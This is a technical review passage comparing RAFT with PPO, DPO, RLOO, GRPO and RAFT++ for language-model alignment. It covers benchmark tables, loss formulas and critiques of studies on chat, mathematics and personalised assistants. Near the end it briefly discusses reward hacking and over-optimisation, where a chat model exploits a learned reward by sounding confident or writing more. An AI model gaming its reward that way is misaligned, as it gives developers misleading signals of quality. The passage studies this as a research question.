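The revised paper included another chat test, on DailyDialog, a dataset of everyday conversations. The reward measured how closely a reply matched the dataset's reply in intent and wording.

| Training | Intent | Wording (METEOR) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 0.147 |
| SFT | 0.481 | 0.170 |
| PPO | 0.471 | 0.161 |
| RAFT | 0.489 | 0.161 |

RAFT did slightly better than PPO on intent and equally well on wording. SFT had the best wording score, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the reward using the dataset's replies as the standard. Matching the dataset's replies is a weak way to judge conversation, because most remarks have many good replies. In one example, an employer explains the company's holiday policy and the dataset's reply asks about sick days. A question about parental leave would have been just as sensible but would have shared fewer words with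 that reply.

The group also made a companion chatbot from Vicuna, an open chat model based on LLaMA. A LessWrong post, *an alternative of ppo towards alignment*, describes a simulated conversation with someone upset about failing an exam. Before RAFT, the chatbot said that it had no feelings and refused to be the person's friend. Afterwards, it repeatedly offered comfort and promised to try to be a friend, while still saying that it was an AI. This shows that RAFT can change a chatbot's manner, but one simulated conversation isn't enough to tell whether the new manner is better for users. Some people would prefer a chatbot more reserved about friendship.

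### The Robin models and a repeated table

The LMFlow paper by Diao and colleagues reports strong scores for the Robin chat models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models at the time. Because the same group developed Robin, LMFlow and RAFT, readers could mistake these scores for evidence in RAFT's favor.

But Robin was trained with instruction tuning, not RAFT, using data from three public collections: ShareGPT, GPT-4-LLM and BELLE. Robin-7B averaged 51.7, compared with 47.6 for LLaMA-7B. Robin-13B averaged 59.1, compared with 51.8 for LLaMA-13B, and ranked sixth on the leaderboard.

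The leaderboard also didn't test chat. It averaged scores on four benchmarks: school science questions, choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and questions that invite common misconceptions. A model can do well on all four and still be unpleasant or unhelpful in conversation.

A table of HH-RLHF results in the LMFlow paper is also confusing. Its reward, perplexity, diversity and length figures are identical to those in the journal version of RAFT, including 2.077 for PPO and 2.294 for RAFT. But the LMFlow caption describes them as averages over eight random seeds on 2,000 test prompts, while the journal version describes a single held-out set of 4,608 prompts. The LMFlow caption matches the one in the earlier revision of the RAFT paper, which reported different models and scores. The old caption was probably left in place when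 the figures changed, so the journal's description is the one to use.

The sample answers in the LMFlow paper also match the revision. They come from an earlier model, trained against a weaker reward model, so they don't illustrate the reward of 2.294.

One of those earlier answers shows how extra detail can mislead. A user asked about the strongest hurricane to hit the United States and mentioned a storm that struck the Florida Keys in 1935. The RAFT model replied in 60 words that a hurricane in 1938 was the second most intense ever recorded and killed more than 6,000 people. The 1938 storm killed several hundred people and was weaker than the 1935 storm. The PPO model correctly replied in 23 words that the 1935 hurricane was stronger than Katrina.

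## Later comparisons with PPO, DPO and critic-free reinforcement learning

Dong and colleagues chose the settings for both RAFT and PPO in the original chat tests. Other researchers have since compared similar methods using their own code, and the rankings vary between studies.

### One round of selection in AlpacaFarm

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways to train LLaMA-7B on 10,000 pairwise preferences. One of them, expert iteration, is the same as a single round of RAFT, though the paper does not call it that. The model generates 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts, a reward model selects the best answer to each prompt, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on the selected answers.

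They measured how often judges preferred each model's answers to 805 instructions over those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. In the first column below, language models supplied the training preferences and judged the results. In the second column, crowdworkers did both. The language-model judges agreed with the majority view of a group of crowdworkers about as often as a single person did (65% against 66%).

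| Method | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, the starting point | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Best-of-1024, without training | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO | 46.8 | not tested |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. With human judges, expert iteration's 1.4-point gain over SFT could therefore be due to chance, but PPO's 10.8-point gain is too large for chance to explain.

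The gap between best-of-n and expert iteration matters most for RAFT, because RAFT depends on the model learning to imitate its own best answers. Expert iteration kept a little over 60% of the gain from best-of-n in simulation, but only about a fifth with people. Dubois and colleagues conclude that training the benefit of best-of-n into a model isn't straightforward.

More rounds might have helped, since RAFT normally runs several. But AlpacaFarm also included Quark, an iterative method that resembles RAFT with global ranking. In each round, Quark trains on the highest-scoring group of answers, with a KL penalty in the loss. Its reward rose during training, but its simulated win rate was 35.6%, slightly below the SFT model's.

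PPO was also faster, reaching its best results in under two hours on eight A100 GPUs, while expert iteration needed about four hours for sampling and up to another hour for SFT. Expert iteration generated 320,000 answers, compared with only 20,000 to 41,000 for PPO before it peaked. In the original RAFT experiments, PPO was slower, partly because its code generated answers inefficiently.

Answer length may account for some of PPO's lead. PPO's answers averaged 620 to 680 characters when it performed best, compared with 458 for expert iteration and 278 for SFT. The crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time.

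### How RLOO uses every answer

A fairer opponent for RAFT is a method that also samples several answers to each prompt. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested one called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). It compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, and its update is

$$g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

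where $r_i$ is the reward after the KL penalty. The other answers do the job of PPO's critic, so RLOO needs one model fewer. Unlike PPO, it also treats the whole answer as a single action and doesn't try to estimate how well an unfinished answer is going.

For the four answers to prompt A in the earlier ranking example, the weights are:

| Reward | Weight in RAFT | Weight in RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.87 |
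| 0.9 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.20 |
| −0.3 | 0 | −1.13 |

RLOO uses all four answers, and here it gives the largest weight to making the worst one less likely. Its weights also depend on how much the scores differ. If two answers score 2.0 and 1.9, RLOO gives them weights of 0.1 and −0.1 and hardly changes the model. RAFT trains on the first at full weight, whether the second scored 1.9 or −5.

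### RAFT, RLOO, PPO and DPO on chat and summaries

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, to summarise Reddit posts, and trained both Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA-7B to chat using the HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 1,000 test prompts with the reference summaries or the dataset's preferred chat answers. The win rates, in per cent, were as follows.

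| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Chat (Pythia) | Chat (LLaMA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, $K=4$ | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, $K=4$ | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, $K=2$ | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, $K=2$ | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO beat RAFT in all six comparisons at equal $K$, and with two answers per prompt it did about as well as RAFT with four. However, a win rate from 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the differences in the two chat results with $K=4$ are too small to show which method is better.

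Sampling four answers per prompt instead of two also helped RAFT more than RLOO, raising RAFT's average win rate by 3.5 points and RLOO's by 0.6. The original RAFT experiments used 8 to 32 answers per prompt, so the remaining gap might have narrowed further at those settings, but RAFT would then have needed several times as many samples to catch up.

With $K=4$, RAFT beat both PPO and DPO on every task. The PPO result on LLaMA is weak evidence about PPO in general, because the PPO model's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 62.4 for RAFT. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model replied in one short sentence, while the RAFT model with $K=4$ explained which muscles are most at risk. GPT-4 chose the more helpful answer, which puts very short ones at a disadvantage. In AlpacaFarm, PPO won with unusually long answers. Neither study separates the effect of the algorithm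 from the effect of length.

People did not check GPT-4's choices here either. The fluency measurements are more favourable to RAFT, whose perplexity on the LLaMA chat task was close to RLOO's and well below PPO's.

### Noisy rewards and a stronger KL penalty

Ahmadian and colleagues also repeated a test that Dong and colleagues had used as evidence for RAFT. They added random noise to the reward model's scores, with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5. Both RAFT and RLOO learned less well, but RAFT's reward fell much further at the two higher noise levels.

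The weights suggest why noise hurts RAFT more. Noise that averages zero makes RLOO's individual updates less precise but doesn't change their average direction, whereas in RAFT it can change which answer is selected. If the true rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the formula for noisy selection given earlier implies that noise with a standard deviation of 3 cuts the gain from selection to 32% of its noise-free size, and noise of 5 cuts it to 20%.

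This doesn't contradict the earlier noise test, in which RAFT did better than PPO because it compared answers to the same prompt with each other, as RLOO also does.

RAFT also did worse than RLOO in tests of the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to the reference model. With a weak penalty ($\beta=0.1$), both ended equally far from the reference model, but RLOO achieved higher reward. With stronger penalties ($\beta$ at 0.25, 0.5 or 1), RAFT achieved lower reward than RLOO and also moved further from the reference model.

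This is expected, because RAFT uses the penalty only to rank answers. At the policy that best balances reward against the penalty, every answer has the same penalised reward. RLOO's weights are then all zero, so training stops. RAFT still selects a top-ranked answer, perhaps by a tiny margin, and trains on it at full weight. Raising $\beta$ in RAFT is therefore not a reliable way to keep the chat model close to its starting point.

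### Mathematics with checkable answers

Two of RAFT's original authors, Hanze Dong and Wei Xiong, led another comparison in 2025. They and their colleagues trained models on mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check. In each iteration, the model sampled four solutions to each of 1,024 problems, and RAFT kept the correct ones. The team tuned the settings of every method and tested the models on three sets of problems, averaging results over 16 attempts per problem.

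| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not tested |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

REINFORCE here is a plain policy-gradient method with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one. GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

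On Qwen, RAFT more than doubled the starting model's score and came within 0.2 points of PPO, using no critic and training only on correct solutions. On Llama, it nearly doubled the score and was one point below PPO.

The same experiments suggest why GRPO does well. When Xiong and colleagues removed problems on which all four sampled solutions were wrong, REINFORCE improved markedly. Subtracting the average reward did not help by itself, and dividing by the standard deviation added little. When every solution is wrong, plain REINFORCE makes each of them less likely without giving the model a correct one to learn from. GRPO gives such groups zero weight, and RAFT keeps nothing from them because it trains only on correct solutions. Much of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE therefore comes from ignoring these groups, as RAFT already did.

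### RAFT++ and the need for clipping

RAFT++ corrects for the fact that the policy changes while it trains on a batch of answers. Let $\rho_t$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. For each token of a kept answer, RAFT++ maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big),$$

which is the PPO objective with every advantage set to 1. Because RAFT++ only ever tries to make tokens more likely, the lower limit has no effect. The expression equals $\rho_t$ up to $1+\epsilon$ and stays flat beyond that.

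The gradient of $\rho_t$ is $\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, so the ratio acts as a weight on the ordinary SFT update. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the weights are:

| Token's probability since sampling | RAFT | Ratios without clipping | RAFT++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Up by 10% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Doubled | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Five times as high | 1 | 5 | 0 |

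In the experiments, using ratios without clipping did worse than plain RAFT. As the third column shows, the more likely a token has become, the more strongly the next unclipped update raises its probability. Plain RAFT also keeps raising it, but never with a weight above 1. Xiong and colleagues similarly hypothesize that even if large ratios are rare, a few unbounded updates can be enough to make training unstable.

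Ahmadian and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about clipping in PPO. It affected less than 5% of the loss in their chat and summary experiments, and training went slightly better without it. Response length may help explain the difference, since the mathematics solutions could run to 4,096 tokens, which gives far more opportunities for an extreme ratio than a chat answer of about 60 tokens.

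### Fast early gains, then a plateau

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first. After about 100 iterations its progress slowed, and GRPO eventually overtook it.

The slowdown came as the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's choices are, levelled off at a low value. Entropy fell much faster with RAFT++ than with GRPO. Training only on correct solutions raises accuracy quickly because it concentrates probability on approaches that already work. But a model that keeps writing nearly the same solution rarely produces a better one, so later rounds have less to select from.

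Chance alone can reduce variety in this way. Suppose a model solves a problem by two valid methods, each half the time. Four samples will split unevenly in 62.5% of cases. RAFT trains on the sampled solutions, so the method that happened to appear more often becomes more likely, and the next round starts with that imbalance. GRPO gives all four solutions zero weight because each is as good as the average, so the balance between the methods does not change.

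Xiong and colleagues tested the link between entropy and progress by raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 on the Llama model. The change mainly affects less likely tokens, because a token with a probability of 0.9 can't become 20% more likely. Entropy stayed higher than with standard RAFT++, and the model achieved higher reward in the later stages. So a higher clipping limit can help to preserve variety, as wrong answers do.

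### Collapse in a very small model

RAFT did less well in a comparison by Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026). In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, they trained three small models on 1,800 school mathematics problems, with LoRA and eight solutions per problem. They also tested RGRA, their simplified version of GRPO, which has neither probability ratios nor clipping. The table gives average scores on five English mathematics tests.

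| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.8 | 17.2 | 32.8 |
| SFT | 18.7 | 14.8 | 27.7 |
| RAFT | 8.7 | 19.0 | 36.0 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 20.1 | 37.3 |
| RGRA | 26.5 | 20.2 | 38.3 |

(The paper prints 13.4 for the untrained Llama model, but its five scores average 17.2.)

RAFT improved the two larger models and came close to GRPO. With the smallest model, reward and answer length both collapsed within 20 training steps. A version of GRPO that ignored below-average answers failed in the same way, though less severely by the end. This supports the view that negative examples can be important for stability.

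Carrino and colleagues describe the collapse as reward hacking, in which a model finds an easy way to earn reward, but that doesn't fit well because the reward fell too. The way the reward was set up may instead be responsible. It gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format, so if all eight solutions were wrong, RAFT would still keep the highest-scoring one, which might be a short, well-formatted wrong answer. Xiong and colleagues avoided this by discarding wrong solutions. The 2026 experiments don't show whether the same filter would have prevented the smallest model's collapse.

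### What carries over to chat

The correction in RAFT++ should carry over to chat most easily, since it depends on how far the policy has moved and not on where the reward comes from. The loss of variety probably carries over too, because Dong and colleagues saw some narrowing in their chat runs, and imitating selected answers works the same way on any subject.

The filtering results transfer less directly to chat, because an ordinary chat reward model has no score below which an answer counts as wrong. It also almost never gives two different answers exactly the same score, so groups in which all answers tie are rare.

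That creates a problem for GRPO as well, because dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 the same weights as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A trivial difference, which may be pure error in the reward model, counts as much as a large one. RAFT has the same weakness, but RLOO does not.

The largest difference from mathematics is that a chat model can learn to exploit a learned reward. A mathematics checker can make mistakes, but a model can't usually raise its score by sounding confident or writing more. More efficient optimisation is therefore a clear benefit in mathematics, but in chat it can also cause over-optimisation sooner. Ahmadian and colleagues say they did not study over-optimisation, so their results don't show whether RLOO or RAFT handles it better.

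### From RAFT to iterative DPO

For chat, several of RAFT's authors turned to iterative DPO, in which the latest model generates new answers, a judge or reward model labels them, and the developer trains on the resulting pairs. Xiong and colleagues cite papers from 2023 and 2024 that use this method, some by members of the RAFT group, and report that it improves greatly on DPO with a fixed dataset.

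The change from RAFT is small. The model still samples several answers and a reward model still ranks them, but the developer keeps the worst answer as well as the best. Writing $y^+$ and $y^-$ for these two, DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

Much of DPO's appeal comes from its loss, which directly lowers the probability of the bad answer, whereas RAFT would ignore that answer. The reference model is part of the loss, so it influences every update and not only the ranking. The downward pressure also weakens as the model learns, because it is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which falls from 0.5 at the start, when $m=0$, to 0.12 once $m$ reaches 2. Sampling, scoring and training remain separate stages, so the developer keeps most of RAFT's convenience.

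DPO has a weakness that RAFT lacks. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so the loss can improve while both answers become less likely. This happens, for example, if the log-probability of the good answer falls by 1 and that of the bad answer falls by 5. The lost probability shifts to other answers, which may include ones that nobody has checked.

The comparisons here don't establish that iterative DPO is better than RAFT. It trailed RAFT by 3.5 points in the mathematics experiments. In *Back to Basics*, RAFT with four answers per prompt beat DPO, but that was the fixed-dataset version of DPO.

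### Personalised assistants

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) tested RAFT, iterative DPO and PPO on a task closer to chat: adapting a Llama model with three billion parameters to individual users, given fewer than 100 choices from each. One dataset has 10 fantasy characters choosing actions in a role-playing game. The other has 8 imaginary users who want questions answered in different styles, such as brief and humorous or detailed and formal. GPT-4o made the choices for all of them.

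They preferred ranking methods to PPO for this task because each user has a separate reward model, and the range of scores can differ between users. If one user's scores are all twice as large, the ranking stays the same, but in PPO the reward counts for twice as much against the KL penalty, so a developer would have to tune PPO again for each user. PPO also has to train a critic, which is hard with so little data.

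The results supported the choice. A language model rated each answer on a five-point scale for how well it suited its user, and compared it with the untrained model's answer.

| Reward model and training method | Gain in rating | Wins against the untrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, PPO | 0.21 | 59.0 |
| Ordinary, iterative DPO | 0.34 | 68.4 |
| Ordinary, RAFT | 0.43 | 74.2 |
| Feature-based, iterative DPO | 0.45 | 77.8 |
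| Feature-based, RAFT | 0.51 | 77.1 |

The feature-based reward model scores an answer on 20 qualities, such as humour, and learns only how much each user cares about them. RAFT and iterative DPO performed about equally well with this reward model.

Most of PPO's deficit came from the question-answering dataset, where it gained 0.08 against RAFT's 0.49. On the role-playing task it nearly matched RAFT, with a gain of 0.34 against 0.37. The sampling loop that Thonet and colleagues describe may also have helped RAFT and DPO, because the first round's candidates include the GPT-4o-written answer that the user chose from the questionnaire. The model could therefore learn from a stronger model's answers as well as its own.

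Unlike in AlpacaFarm, training here did much better than best-of-N selection, which gained only 0.14 with the ordinary reward model. Repeated rounds may partly explain this, because they let the model reach styles it would rarely have produced at the start. Because the study used simulated users and an automated judge, it can't show whether real people would notice the difference.

### Rejection sampling as one stage among several

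Developers can combine RAFT with the other methods. Lambert notes that rejection sampling can follow instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from a reward model, or reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Llama 2-Chat, an early example, went through several rounds of rejection sampling before PPO.

A round of rejection sampling before DPO or reinforcement learning gives either method a better model to start from. The entropy results suggest keeping this round short, because methods such as RLOO and GRPO learn from the differences between answers in a group, and a model that has already settled on one way of answering will produce nearly identical answers.

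When rejection sampling follows reinforcement learning, it turns the trained model's best answers into an ordinary SFT dataset. The developer can mix that dataset with other data or use it to train a different model. Losing variety in the answers matters less at this point if no further exploration follows.

The choice of prompts also depends on the stage. Reusing those from the first round of SFT is simplest, but Lambert warns that this can cause some overfitting. He also describes rejection sampling as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference training, so published accounts give only a rough idea of how developers combine it with other training methods.
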